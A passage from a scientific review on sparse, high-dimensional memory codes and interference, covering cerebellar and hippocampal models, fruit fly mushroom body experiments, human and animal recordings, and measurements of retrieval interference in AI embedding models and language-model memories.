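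Models of specific behaviours mostly followed this division. Learning to predict the movement of a two-jointed arm worked best with much denser activity than learning random categories did. A model of odour learning in the fly, with 50 inputs and seven connections per cell, did best with fewer than 10% of its cells active. Learning to adjust the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns worked well across a wide range in the fraction of active cells.

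The best number of connections per cell was small for all the smooth functions. How the variables were distributed across the inputs mattered more. When each of 7,000 input fibres carried a random mixture of the three variables, cells with four connections learned about as well as cells connected to every fibre. When each fibre carried only one variable, the cells with four connections did much worse, and adding fibres did not help.

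Random wiring helps much less when the inputs are redundant. If all the fibres for each variable carried exactly the same signal, a cell with four connections chosen from three groups of fibres could receive only 15 different mixtures. A layer of 200,000 such cells would contain many copies of each mixture and few distinct responses.

### Two models of the dentate gyrus

The dentate gyrus, the first stage of the hippocampus, receives input from the entorhinal cortex and sends output to a region called CA3. A full-scale model of this pathway in rodents has 50,000 entorhinal cells, 500,000 granule cells, 2,500 inhibitory cells and 200,000 CA3 cells. The model receives 100 patterns that share a common component to different degrees, so their correlations cover a wide range. The model's separation score is 0 if correlations between patterns pass through unchanged on average and 1 if they disappear.

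The granule cells score 0.56, and the whole pathway to CA3 scores 0.80. A plain random layer with 5% of its cells active would score about 0.47, according to the output-overlap curve. In a simplified version of the circuit, changing the ratio of input cells to output cells from 1:10 to 10:1 has little effect on the score. This fits the earlier finding that adding cells does not lower the average overlap if the fraction of active cells stays the same.

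Inhibition has a much larger effect. Removing both the rhythmic inhibition from outside the layer and the inhibition between granule cells substantially impairs separation. With only the rhythmic inhibition, separation works well only when that inhibition closely matches the excitation in strength.

Unlike the cerebellar model, this one separates patterns better with more connections. When each granule cell contacts 47 CA3 cells instead of 15, with weaker synapses to compensate, the separation score from granule cells to CA3 rises from 0.37 to 0.61. This score measures the correlation between patterns, not how quickly a readout learns from them, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

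van der Meer and Grasman (2026), in *Sparse Firing and Connectivity in Neurogenesis Improve Pattern Separation and Memory*, measured memory as well as separation. Their much smaller network has 100 input neurons and 500 granule cells, joined by connections that work in both directions so that it can rebuild a pattern from a cue. They created families of similar patterns from five originals and trained the network on ten groups of 45 patterns, one group after another. They tested each group immediately after training and again after the last group, to find out whether older memories hindered new learning and whether new learning overwrote older memories.

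The researchers compared 11 versions of the network, running each ten times. Some versions added newborn granule cells, which the adult dentate gyrus can produce. These cells made up 15% of the layer. Each started with one input connection and gained up to five as it matured.

Limiting the activity of all granule cells improved recall considerably, but the network learned later groups less well and lost some of its memory of earlier ones. Adding newborn cells that were exempt from this limit almost eliminated both problems. Newborn cells caused strong interference if they had all their connections from the start or were subject to the limit.

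Van der Meer and Grasman identify sparse firing in mature cells as the main cause of the improvement. Sparse firing produced the largest change in pattern separation and greatly improved recall. But interference nearly disappeared only when the model also included sparsely connected newborn cells, which did not increase separation any further. Van der Meer and Grasman suggest that a continuing supply of unspecialized cells spreads memories more widely.

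In another comparison, making the newborn cells more excitable greatly reduced separation but left recall about the same. The separation measure sums differences in spike counts, so it may reflect how much the cells fire as well as which ones fire. Even so, these results are a reason not to use separation alone as a measure of memory.

### Why the models disagree about sparse activity

The simulations used different inputs and judged success in different ways:

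| Simulation | Inputs | Test | Effect of sparse activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayco-Gajic and colleagues | Nearby fibres correlated | Speed of learning random classes | Weak predictor; harmful when extreme |
| Xie and colleagues, categories | Random patterns with noisy copies | Errors on the noisy copies | Best below 10% active |
| Xie and colleagues, smooth functions | Points described by a few variables | Error at new points | Often worse than denser activity |
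| van der Meer and Grasman | Families of similar patterns | Recall after learning groups in turn | Better recall, but some interference without newborn cells |

The order of training is a likely reason why the cerebellar model and the model with newborn cells gave conflicting results. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues presented all 640 patterns on every pass, so the classifier could repeatedly correct the errors that one pattern caused for another. Correlations mainly slow learning under this kind of training, as they do with repeated use of the delta rule. Van der Meer and Grasman trained their network on one group of patterns after another, so it could not repair older memories after new learning. Sparse activity can help then because each new memory changes the connections of fewer cells.

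The two studies also made activity sparse in different ways. Raising the threshold in the cerebellar model removes activity that the classifier could have used. In the dentate model, a penalty during learning changes the connections themselves, so the network can adapt its code to the lower activity. Neither network was trained on the other's task, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the inputs, the order of training or the method of reducing activity.

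The type of input correlation also matters. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues distinguish correlations between neighbouring fibres from the clusters of similar patterns that Babadi and Sompolinsky studied. In the cluster model, fibres can be independent across stimuli even though two views of one stimulus are very similar. A circuit that removes correlations between fibres may still amplify the noise between those views. The simple version of the cerebellar model had no such noise, and its classifier was tested on the patterns it had learned. Its eightfold gain is therefore weak evidence of how well it would recognize a new view of a familiar stimulus.

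### What chosen inputs cannot settle

The benefit of four random connections depends on what signals the fibres are assumed to carry. Xie and colleagues note an alternative theory that granule cells selectively sample fibres with very similar signals, which would make the signals more reliable instead of recoding them. Simulations can show how well either arrangement would work, but they can't determine which one an animal has.

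Cayco-Gajic and colleagues used random classes in their tests because researchers know little about which features of granule-cell activity matter to Purkinje cells. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that such tests will favour activity that is too sparse if the cerebellum mostly learns smooth relationships.

A simulation cannot establish why a circuit evolved. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues propose that evolution has preserved the wiring of the granule-cell layer for 300 to 400 million years because it improves learning. Their model shows that this wiring can help learning, but evolution could have preserved it for other reasons, such as saving space.

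The most direct test would compare mossy fibres with granule cells in a living animal, using the total variance and population correlation of each. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues calculate that researchers would have to record a large fraction of the cells in the same small region, because correlations between pairs can miss the effect.

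## Recordings and interventions in animals and people

Recording a large share of a circuit's cells is easier when the circuit is small. Each side of a fruit fly's brain has a mushroom body with only about 2,000 Kenyon cells. Researchers can map these cells' connections, and they can image the cells' activity and silence chosen neurons while the fly learns. The fly therefore provides some of the best evidence on whether real memory codes are nearly orthogonal and whether memory worsens when they become less so.

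### How random is the fly's wiring?

Odour signals reach the mushroom body through projection neurons in 51 channels, most of which carry the output of a single type of smell receptor. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) cites experiments in which an odour activated 59% of the projection neurons on average but only 6% of the Kenyon cells. If each odour activated a random selection of cells, two unrelated odours would have an overlap of 0.59 in the projection neurons and 0.06 in the Kenyon cells.

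The number of Kenyon cells differs between flies. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports 1,917 on one side of one brain and about 2,590 on each side of another, where some types of Kenyon cell sample fewer odour channels. According to *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (2020), the average Kenyon cell has 5.6 claw-like endings, each gripping the terminal of a projection neuron. In *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) note that more than half of a cell's inputs must be active together before it fires, which is the kind of threshold the models assume.

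The models also assume that each cell's inputs are random, which is only partly true. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) mapped the connections with an electron microscope and found that projection neurons that respond to food odours converge on particular types of Kenyon cell more often than chance would predict. In their simulation, this wiring discriminated odours less well than random wiring, except when all the signals came through those projection neurons.

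*Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2025) reports that individual cells still draw their inputs at random, but that some types of projection neuron connect up to 15 times as often as others. If ten of the 51 channels connected 15 times as often as the rest, two random connections would share a channel about 6% of the time instead of 2%, the same rate as with 16 equally likely channels.

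Two other 2025 papers, *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* and *Odour representations supporting ethology-relevant categorisation and discrimination in the Drosophila mushroom body*, also find a mixture of structure and randomness. The few Kenyon cells that receive visual signals show a similar mixture. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2024) finds that they sample their inputs at random, but that only 469 of the brain's 7,851 visual projection neurons supply them, directly or indirectly.

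The biases are probably useful, because favouring certain channels should make it easier to generalize between odours from similar natural sources, as Parnas and colleagues point out. They also report that the odours with the most similar Kenyon-cell codes in one fly tend to have the most similar codes in other flies.

### Blocking the APL neuron

Each side of the fly's brain has one anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron, which is inhibitory. Kenyon cells excite it and it inhibits them, so inhibition grows when more of them respond to an odour. In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) removed this inhibition and measured the effects on the odour codes and memory.

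Researchers gave flies a protein that blocks a neuron's output at 32 °C but not at 21 °C. Their genetic method switched the protein on at random, so some flies had it in both APL neurons, some in one and some in neither. They tested 694 flies individually and then dissected each one to see which neurons contained the protein. Flies with the protein in neither neuron served as controls, with the same genes and the same exposure to heat.

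Images of the Kenyon cells' responses to seven odours showed that blocking APL made the codes denser and more correlated. In the memory test, flies received electric shocks while smelling a 4:1 mixture of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate. Five minutes later, they chose between this mixture and another odour. When the other odour was a 1:4 mixture of the same two chemicals, flies with both APL neurons blocked did worse than controls at 32 °C but not at 21 °C. When it was δ-decalactone, a very different odour, they did as well as controls at both temperatures.

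The images match this result. Blocking APL increased the correlation between the codes for the two mixtures, so memory failed only for that pair. The block did not increase the correlation between the codes for the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone, which excites few receptor neurons.

Even in intact flies, the codes for the two mixtures were probably far from orthogonal. Lin and colleagues estimate that the two ingredients produce projection-neuron patterns with a correlation of 0.55. If responses to the ingredients add linearly, the patterns for the two mixtures have a correlation of about 0.8. According to the output-overlap curve, their codes would share about half of their active cells when 5% of cells respond, and about 80% when half do. This rough estimate suggests that a fly can tell two odours apart despite a large overlap, but does so less well when the overlap grows further.

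Lin and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test described here of whether overlap harms memory, because they changed the codes, measured the change and tested the kind of memory that the codes support. However, they did not change the number of Kenyon cells or the connections those cells receive from the projection neurons. The experiment is therefore evidence that inhibition and sparse activity help memory, but it provides little evidence about the contribution of high dimension.

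Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking APL might have harmed discrimination in some other way. They write that ruling this out would require creating memories by activating arbitrary groups of Kenyon cells while controlling the groups' sizes and overlaps, which was impossible at the time. The normal performance with δ-decalactone is evidence against a general failure to learn. But telling the mixtures apart is harder, so a mild general impairment might show up only there.

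Other experiments complicate the link between APL and overlap:

- Prisco and colleagues found that APL evens out the input to Kenyon cells. Octanol drives the projection neurons harder than another odour, methylcyclohexanol, but the two odours produce equally strong responses in the Kenyon cells' claws. Blocking APL can therefore change the strength of a response as well as its overlap with others.
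- In fly larvae, silencing APL impaired learning to associate one odour with sugar, according to *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* (2018). This task has no second odour to confuse with the first, although the paper suggests that larvae may still need sparse codes to distinguish the odour from its surroundings.
- *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* (2025) notes that treatments that increase Kenyon-cell activity have improved memory in some studies and worsened it in others.

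Differences in how much Kenyon-cell activity rose may explain some of the conflicting results. Earlier researchers had improved learning by reducing APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter, GABA. Lin and colleagues repeated this treatment and found that it raised Kenyon-cell activity only slightly, without making the codes denser or clearly more correlated. A small rise in activity may strengthen recall without causing much confusion. *Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body* also links broader responses to better learning. Flies readily learned odours that activated more than 20% of their Kenyon cells but had difficulty learning those that activated fewer than 10%.

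Flies can also treat the same two codes differently depending on the choice they face. Parnas and colleagues describe flies that were punished when exposed to odour A but not when exposed to a similar odour, A′. The flies preferred A′ when they could move directly between the two, but avoided it as if it were A when they had to choose between A′ and an unrelated odour. The overlap between the codes had not changed, so confusion in a behavioural test does not directly measure overlap.

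### Changing the number of cells or connections

Testing the effect of dimension requires changing the number of Kenyon cells. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) shows that each Kenyon cell in the developing fly keeps its usual number of inputs when the number of cells changes, so researchers can alter the dimension of the code without rewiring every cell.

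Ahmed, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Input density tunes Kenyon cell sensory responses in the Drosophila mushroom body*, changed the number of Kenyon cells in some flies and the number of inputs per cell in others. Flies with fewer Kenyon cells could still perform simple odour discrimination, and flies with extra cells did better than normal. Changing the number of cells did not affect how selectively each one responded, but when each cell had more inputs, the odour codes overlapped more and the flies became worse at telling odours apart.

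A calculation with the output-overlap curve suggests why the number of cells has a limited effect. If odours were random vectors in 51 dimensions, their typical overlap would be 0.14, and codes with 5% of cells active would inherit an overlap of about 0.03. Having only 2,000 Kenyon cells adds a scatter of 0.022, which brings the typical centred overlap to 0.038. Doubling the number of cells would reduce this only to 0.035, and halving it would raise it to 0.045. Real odours are more correlated than random vectors, so the inherited overlap is probably larger and the number of cells matters even less to the total. Extra cells can still help by giving the output neurons a stronger or more reliable signal.

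### Two kinds of separation in the dentate gyrus

The hippocampus is much harder to test. In *Assessments of dentate gyrus function*, Borzello, Ramirez and colleagues (2023) report that the rat dentate gyrus has about five granule cells for every cell that supplies its main input from the entorhinal cortex. The fly has about 40 Kenyon cells per odour channel. Borzello and colleagues compare seven theories of what the dentate gyrus does. All seven rely on distinct patterns for different experiences, but only one attributes them mainly to the larger number of cells.

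In *Pattern separation in the dentate gyrus and CA3 of the hippocampus*, Leutgeb and colleagues (2007) recorded from rats in an enclosure whose walls changed gradually from a square to a circle. Small changes in shape altered where and how strongly cells in the dentate gyrus fired, but mostly the same cells remained active. Moving the rats to a different room activated a largely different group of cells in CA3. The overlap between two memories therefore depends on whether one counts the active cells they share or compares the cells' firing at each location.

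GoodSmith, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial Representations of Granule Cells and Mossy Cells of the Dentate Gyrus*, found that granule cells fire very sparsely, while mossy cells, another type of excitatory cell, fire in many places and environments. Some of the very active cells in earlier recordings may therefore have been mossy cells, which would have made the granule cells' code look denser than it is.

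Recording distinct patterns in the dentate gyrus does not show that the dentate gyrus made them distinct. Madar, Ewell and Jones (2019) point out in *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons* that the patterns could already be distinct in the entorhinal cortex. Several studies found more similar patterns there, but the researchers did not record both regions at the same time, and the recorded cells were unlikely to be connected to one another.

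Madar and colleagues stimulated the fibres that enter the dentate gyrus in slices of mouse brain, using sets of five irregular pulse trains. They repeated each set ten times and recorded the output of single granule cells. To compare two trains, they divided time into bins of 10 milliseconds and correlated the spike counts. This treats each train as a vector with one coordinate per time bin instead of one per neuron.

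In all 102 sets of recordings, from 28 granule cells, the outputs were less correlated than the inputs. Correlation fell by about the same proportion for similar and dissimilar trains. Inhibitory interneurons reduced correlation less than granule cells did. CA3 cells reduced it slightly more than granule cells, although the researchers had to weaken inhibition to make the CA3 cells fire. The reduction was smaller with longer time bins.

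Unreliable firing also lowers correlations, but it would not make memories easier to tell apart. Madar and colleagues analysed the noise in their recordings and concluded that simple randomness could not explain the drop in correlations. Their experiment shows that single cells can make the timing of signals less similar, but it did not measure the overlap between the large groups of cells that store a memory.

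Interventions link the dentate gyrus to memory but do not isolate overlap as the cause. Damage to it makes similar memories harder to tell apart, according to studies cited by Madar and colleagues. Borzello and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers reactivated granule cells that had been active during a frightening experience, and the animals froze as if they remembered it. Recall in these experiments depends on reusing the same cells. A circuit that gave every new input a new code would not reuse them, so several theories hold that the dentate gyrus separates patterns during learning and restores old ones during recall.

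### A separate code for each hidden seed

Chickadees hide food in many places and return to it later, so researchers know when each memory begins. Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024), in *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, recorded from the hippocampus as the birds hid and retrieved food. Each time a bird hid an item, a small group of neurons fired briefly in a pattern specific to that event, and the pattern returned when the bird retrieved the item.

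The researchers call these patterns barcodes. Barcodes for neighbouring sites were uncorrelated, even though the memories had much in common. They resemble the random codes that Anderson and Hopfield assumed in their models. The same barcode reappears when the memory is retrieved, so noise alone does not explain the lack of correlation between different barcodes.

Ordinary place cells were active at the same time, and their activity was similar at nearby sites. The bird's full activity pattern therefore had one part that was similar for nearby sites and another, the barcode, that identified the event. A memory that used only the barcode as its key would have little interference, whereas one that used the full pattern would still have some interference between neighbouring sites. The recordings do not show which key the bird's brain uses, and the researchers did not alter the barcodes to test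 whether memory depends on them.

### The dispute over the human hippocampus

Electrodes implanted in people with severe epilepsy sometimes pick up *concept cells*, each of which might respond to different photographs of one actor and to the actor's written name. In *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus* (2020), Quian Quiroga argued that these cells respond in much the same way whatever the context. On this view, the brain uses some of the same neurons to store two experiences involving the same person, and it links related concepts through partial overlap between their groups of cells.

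If this is right, overlap in the human hippocampus is partly a way to store associations, which would also explain why people can easily apply what they know about someone in a new setting. The groups of cells for unrelated concepts could still be nearly orthogonal, because each concept activates few neurons. Quian Quiroga's objection concerns experiences that share content, which should get distinct codes according to the theory of pattern separation.

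Suthana, Ekstrom and colleagues defended pattern separation in a 2021 reply, and Rolls did so in another. Recordings of concept cells can't show by themselves whether pattern separation occurs, because most experiments on these cells compare clearly different people and places, whereas pattern separation matters most for things that are nearly alike. The electrodes also record from few neurons, and those neurons are seldom known to be in the dentate gyrus.

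Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, later reported cells that fit the opposing view. In recordings from 30 people, some hippocampal neurons responded to one combination of items in a memory but not to any single item. The human hippocampus may therefore contain both kinds of cell, much as the chickadee's contains place cells and barcodes.

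Some separation may take place before signals reach the hippocampus. *Hippocampal Discoveries* (Rolls, 2024) describes recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, which represents faces and objects. Information about what the animal saw grew in proportion to the number of neurons for the first 10 to 20 of the most selective ones. This suggests that these few neurons carried little redundant information, since redundant neurons would have added less and less, but it cannot establish how many effective dimensions the whole population has.

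### Dense activity in the cerebellum

Marr and Albus expected only a few per cent of cerebellar granule cells to be active at once. Giovannucci, Badura and colleagues imaged these cells while mice learned to blink before a puff of air (*Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning*, 2017). By the end of training, two-thirds of the monitored cells responded in anticipation of the blink. The cells' activity also rose and fell together from trial to trial, so the code was both dense and redundant.

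If two codes each activate two-thirds of the cells, they must share at least half of their active cells, however large the population is. Such codes cannot be nearly orthogonal unless the circuit measures activity relative to a baseline. Dense activity may still suit this task, as it often suited smooth movements in the circuit models.

In *Cerebellar granule cell axons support high-dimensional representations*, Lanore, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues (2021) recorded hundreds of granule-cell axons in spontaneously moving mice and found that their activity had many effective dimensions. Activity in different behavioural states, such as moving and resting, varied along orthogonal directions.

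The choice of task could explain much of the disagreement. A mouse that repeatedly makes the same movement produces few distinct patterns, and an experiment cannot reveal more dimensions than the number of patterns it samples. A circuit whose activity is low-dimensional in a simple task may therefore still be capable of high-dimensional activity. Even when activity is high-dimensional across many spontaneous movements, the codes for two similar movements may not be nearly orthogonal.

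### Compression instead of expansion?

In *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025) question whether people tell similar memories apart by expanding the code. They suggest that the brain instead uses lossy compression, which discards some details, including those that similar images share. They tested this idea on five existing datasets from the mnemonic similarity task, in which people see pictures of everyday objects and must later recognize that a similar picture (a lure) is not the original.

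The researchers ran the pictures through artificial neural networks and measured the distance between each original and its lure in the networks' features. They used these distances to estimate which pictures a limited code would confuse, and used that estimate to calculate the "lossiness" of compressing the original into the lure. Lures with greater lossiness were easier to tell from the originals. The rank correlation was between 0.25 and 0.40 for networks that process visual features, and between 0.09 and 0.19 for those that capture meaning. Networks that had learned only to reconstruct individual pictures showed no such relationship.

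Greater lossiness was also associated with better individual performance in 21 of 24 tests across four behavioural datasets. But discarding too much information impaired recognition. Both immediately and a week later, people more often mistook the lure for the original when the picture was one that lost more information per unit of distortion.

The fifth dataset contained brain scans of 48 people. Zhou and colleagues compared activity when people correctly rejected a lure with activity when they mistook it for the original. People whose activity had fewer dimensions on correct trials than on incorrect ones tended to perform better. This held in two visual areas and two parts of the hippocampus, with correlations between −0.36 and −0.44. An increase in dimension was not associated with better performance in any region.

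These measures are all indirect. Lossiness is calculated from the cosine distance between pictures in an artificial network, so much of the behavioural result may just mean that less similar pictures are easier to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem and argue that compression also explains how the distances arise. They got similar results with other estimates of lossiness, but these also measure properties of the pictures rather than of anyone's memory.

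The brain scans measure blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing many thousands of neurons. Two memories could activate entirely different neurons within a block and produce the same signal. The scans also could not separate the dentate gyrus, where theory predicts expansion, from CA3. The neurons could therefore use a sparse, expanded code even though the scans show fewer dimensions.

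Compression and expansion can also work together. Centring is a simple form of compression, because it removes the direction all the patterns share. A circuit could discard shared features in the visual cortex and then expand what remains in the hippocampus. Zhou and colleagues accept that both processes can help, depending on the task, and suggest that compression is more useful when the inputs are redundant and vary in only a few ways.

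### What a small sample of neurons can reveal

Most recordings capture a tiny share of the neurons in a mammal's memory circuit. With 100 randomly chosen neurons, the measured correlation between the codes for two memories typically differs from the true one by about 0.1. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish similar codes from nearly orthogonal ones, but not to distinguish a true correlation of 0.02 from 0.

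Sparse codes are even harder to compare. If 5% of neurons are active in each memory, a sample of 100 neurons contains about five active ones per memory. Two random codes would share none of these in 77% of samples. Even if the codes shared 20% of their active neurons, four times as many as chance predicts, about a third of samples would contain no shared active neurons.

Correlations this small can still matter. Suppose a region with 500,000 neurons stores 10,000 memories in a linear associative memory. Random centred codes would give an interference energy of 0.02. If every pair of codes instead had a correlation of 0.02, which is too small to detect in one pair, the energy would be about 4, or 200 times as much.

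Averaging over many pairs of memories can reveal such a correlation. Fifty memories give 1,225 pairs, which reduces the uncertainty in the average to roughly 0.003 if the errors are nearly independent. But an average near 0 does not rule out clusters of similar memories. These clusters affect the squared correlations, and sampling 100 neurons adds about 0.01 to each squared correlation by chance. In the example, that is 25 times the true value of 0.0004. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator removes this error on average, but the estimate remains uncertain with few neurons.

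Noise makes codes look more distinct than they are. If unreliable firing lowers the correlation between two recordings of the same memory to 0.5, two memories with a true correlation of 0.4 will appear to have a correlation of 0.2. Researchers can correct for this if they record each memory more than once, as Madar and colleagues did with their pulse trains.

Recordings that miss silent neurons can also hide overlap. In the earlier example in which half the units never fire, two codes share 10% of their active units instead of 5%. Electrodes usually detect a neuron only when it fires, so a recording may include only the half that ever fires. Within that half, chance predicts an overlap of 10%, so the codes appear uncorrelated.

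## Measurements of interference in trained AI systems

Trained AI systems have none of these sampling problems. Researchers can also change the storage rule or the readout without changing the vectors. When a memory built on learned vectors fails, they can therefore work out whether the vectors or something else in the memory caused the failure.

### A memory that failed at five facts

Zahn and colleagues used MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model, to turn questions of the form "What is the [attribute] of [entity]?" into keys with 384 coordinates. They used embeddings of the answers as values. All the questions followed one template, so the keys had a mean overlap of about 0.7. Random vectors with the same number of coordinates would overlap by 0 ± 0.05.

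The memory was an additive matrix, and all its connections shrank by 1% before each new pair was added. To answer a question, the program multiplied the matrix by the key and returned the stored value closest to the output. The researchers also tested laboratory measurements of wines, where facts about the same property had a mean overlap of 0.96. The fourth column below is the accuracy multiplied by the number of facts. The last column gives the results of a search that keeps each fact in its own slot and picks the key closest to the question.

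| Data | Facts stored | Accuracy, additive memory | Facts recalled | Accuracy, nearest-key search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template questions | 5 | 40% | 2 | 100% |
| Template questions | 10 | 20% | 2 | 100% |
| Template questions | 75 | 1.3% | 1 | 100% |
| Wine measurements | 10 | 13.3% | 1.3 | 100% |
| Wine measurements | 1,000 | 0.17% | 1.7 | 57.5% |
| Wine measurements | 10,000 | 0.02% | 2 | 28% |

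The additive memory recalled only one or two facts, no matter how many it held. We would expect this if it gave nearly the same answer to every question.

Overlap between the keys alone cannot produce this result, because a readout that picks the best match still succeeds when the values are orthogonal. The 1% decay would make this readout fail only for a fact followed by at least 36 others, because 0.99³⁶ is just below the keys' overlap of 0.7.

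The values must therefore have overlapped too, or some facts must have had the same answer. Zahn and colleagues drew the answers from a fixed vocabulary, and they report overlaps for the keys but not for the values. Suppose every pair of keys overlaps by 0.7 and every pair of values by about 0.5. The right value then has an initial advantage of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 over any rival. But the other stored values also contribute to the output, each with a strength of 0.7, and they most increase the score of the candidate that resembles them most. With five facts, a rival wins if its average overlap with the three remaining values exceeds the right value's by 0.07. With 75 facts, an excess of 0.003 is enough, so the most typical answer in the collection wins almost every time.

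Another of their tests fits this account. The same kind of memory held six facts about an invented country, and in every trial it correctly answered a question that required three of them. Those facts concerned different things (a capital, an export, a price), so their answers had less in common.

Storing the values with the pseudo-inverse would also have helped, since it could recall every value exactly with only 75 keys in 384 dimensions. But with a mean overlap of 0.7 between keys, it would multiply the variance of any noise in the cue by at least about three, so it might still fail on questions with different wording.

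Zahn and colleagues call the failure "geometric, not architectural" and conclude that no increase in capacity can overcome it. The nearest-key results contradict the first claim, because the same embeddings gave perfect recall of the template facts with a different architecture. Elsewhere they describe their claim more modestly, as being about the existence of interference rather than the performance of any particular system. That weaker claim is true of additive storage. Their results show that additive storage of similar keys with similar values can fail after a handful of facts, even in 384 dimensions.

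Their test of corrections is weaker evidence than it looks, because the additive memory recalled only about one fact even before they changed any. After they changed 10 of the 100 stored facts, it returned the right value for only one of the other 90 (1.1%), and they say the changes corrupted the rest.

They also tested a modern Hopfield network, the dense associative memory with an exponential rule, on facts from Wikipedia. The facts had a mean overlap of only 0.10. The network weights each stored pattern by exp(β × overlap), where β sets the steepness. At β = 8, accuracy fell from 97% with 100 facts to 10.5% with 1,000. At β = 1, accuracy was 10% with just ten facts.

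The chosen steepness, β, explains much of this. For a perfect cue, the right pattern outweighs one with an overlap of 0.1 by a factor of exp(0.9β), which is about 2.5 at β = 1 and 1,300 at β = 8. Three unrelated facts can therefore together outweigh the right one at β = 1, while it takes about 1,300 at β = 8. A larger β would postpone the collapse. As β grows without limit, the network would pick the nearest key, a method that still scored 88% at 1,000 facts and 45.7% at 16,309.

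Zahn and colleagues recommend storing each fact at an address computed from its subject and attribute. Facts at different addresses do not interfere, and lookup was always correct when the program had both the subject and the attribute. A question in ordinary language does not supply the address, so the system must first search for the right fact by similarity, and similar facts are hard to tell apart when the question is imprecise. That search was 45.7% accurate.

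### How many dimensions do learned vectors use?

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, make a similar argument from tests of five kinds of memory. All five authors work at Sentra, a San Francisco company, and they declare financial interests in Dynamis Labs. They computed the effective dimension D for three models, from which the typical overlap after centring follows as 1/√D:

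| Vectors | Coordinates d | Effective dimension D | Typical overlap | Typical overlap if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM embeddings | 384 | 127 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BGE-large embeddings | 1,024 | 158 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model | 3,584 | 17.9 | 0.24 | 0.017 |

The language model's hidden states overlap about 14 times as much as random vectors would. A few directions with very large variance are enough to bring D down to 18, so the model may use more than 18 directions. Those with less variance may still carry information that a readout can amplify.

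The two embedding models come much closer to random vectors. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by the same group, estimated that BGE-large has about 16 effective dimensions. That estimate used embeddings already projected onto their leading directions, which discards many small eigenvalues. With D at 158, the typical overlap is 0.08, compared with 0.25 for D at 16.

Zahn and colleagues also used MiniLM. In this model, the mean overlap was 0.10 among varied Wikipedia facts and 0.7 among template questions, so the severe crowding in their first experiment came mostly from the choice of facts.

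Barman and colleagues argue that the number of directions in which an embedding's close neighbours vary matters more for search than D does. This number is only about 10 to 15. It matters because a search for the nearest item has to distinguish the right memory from these neighbours. D is more useful for an additive memory, where every stored item contributes to the error.

The theorem on forgetting treats a memory as lost once a competitor falls within a fixed angle θ of it. If competitors keep arriving forever, one eventually will. This would also happen with random vectors in any finite number of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't identify a drawback specific to organizing memory by meaning. Dimension still matters a great deal, because the share of competitors within a small angle θ is roughly proportional to θ raised to the power of the local dimension. At θ = 0.1 radians, each extra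 local dimension makes such competitors about ten times rarer.

### Near neighbours and recall

To measure forgetting, Barman and colleagues stored 100 facts from Wikipedia as BGE-large embeddings, added up to 10,000 competing items, and queried the memory with noisy copies of the originals. The noise grew with the simulated age of the memory. There was almost no forgetting without competitors, but with 10,000 of them, accuracy fell with age along a curve similar to human forgetting. The similarity is partly due to a decay parameter that the researchers tuned to match their earlier result. The effect of adding competitors does not depend on that tuning.

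Another test used more than 14,000 questions about facts that Qwen2.5-7B had learned in training. A question's neighbours were the related sentences in a sample of Wikipedia, defined as those with an overlap above 0.4 in BGE-large. Accuracy was 100% for questions with fewer than 50 neighbours, 25.7% for those with 50 to 200, and 11.3% for those with more than 1,000.

This result is a correlation, and the researchers measured the overlaps in a different model from the one that answered the questions. Questions with many neighbours may be harder for other reasons, such as that they are about less distinctive people. The perfect score in the first group is surprising for a model of this size, and may mean that the group was small or unusually easy.

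When the facts were in the prompt, Qwen answered almost perfectly with fewer than 100 competitors but was almost never correct with 200 or more. Overlap may not be the cause here either, because in another test the same set-up failed whenever filler text separated repetitions of a fact. Barman and colleagues attributed that failure to the limits of the context window.

A word-list test shows how an exact record can prevent false matches caused by overlap between embeddings. People who study a list such as *bed*, *rest* and *tired* often falsely remember *sleep*. At a threshold that rejected all unrelated words, the embedding memory accepted 58% of related words that were not on the list. The language model, which had the list in its prompt, accepted none.

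### Padding and orthogonalizing the vectors

Barman and colleagues tried to reduce interference by padding the BGE-large vectors with zeros, from 1,024 coordinates to 4,096. They conclude that extra nominal dimensions do not help. But padding with zeros cannot change any overlap, because it leaves dot products and lengths the same. The test therefore does not show whether dimensions that carry new information would help, and a wider trained model might have such dimensions.

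Oddly, the reported measure of forgetting did fall, from 0.831 for the original vectors to 0.308 for the longest ones. The noise in the queries may explain this. The total amount of noise stayed the same but was spread across all the coordinates, so three-quarters of it fell on the padding, where every stored memory is 0 and noise does no harm.

They also made 500 vectors orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt method, which takes each vector in turn and subtracts the parts that lie along earlier ones. The mean overlap fell below 0.0001, and the accuracy of nearest-neighbour search fell to 0. This follows almost by definition, because finding meaningful neighbours relies on the overlaps that the method removed.

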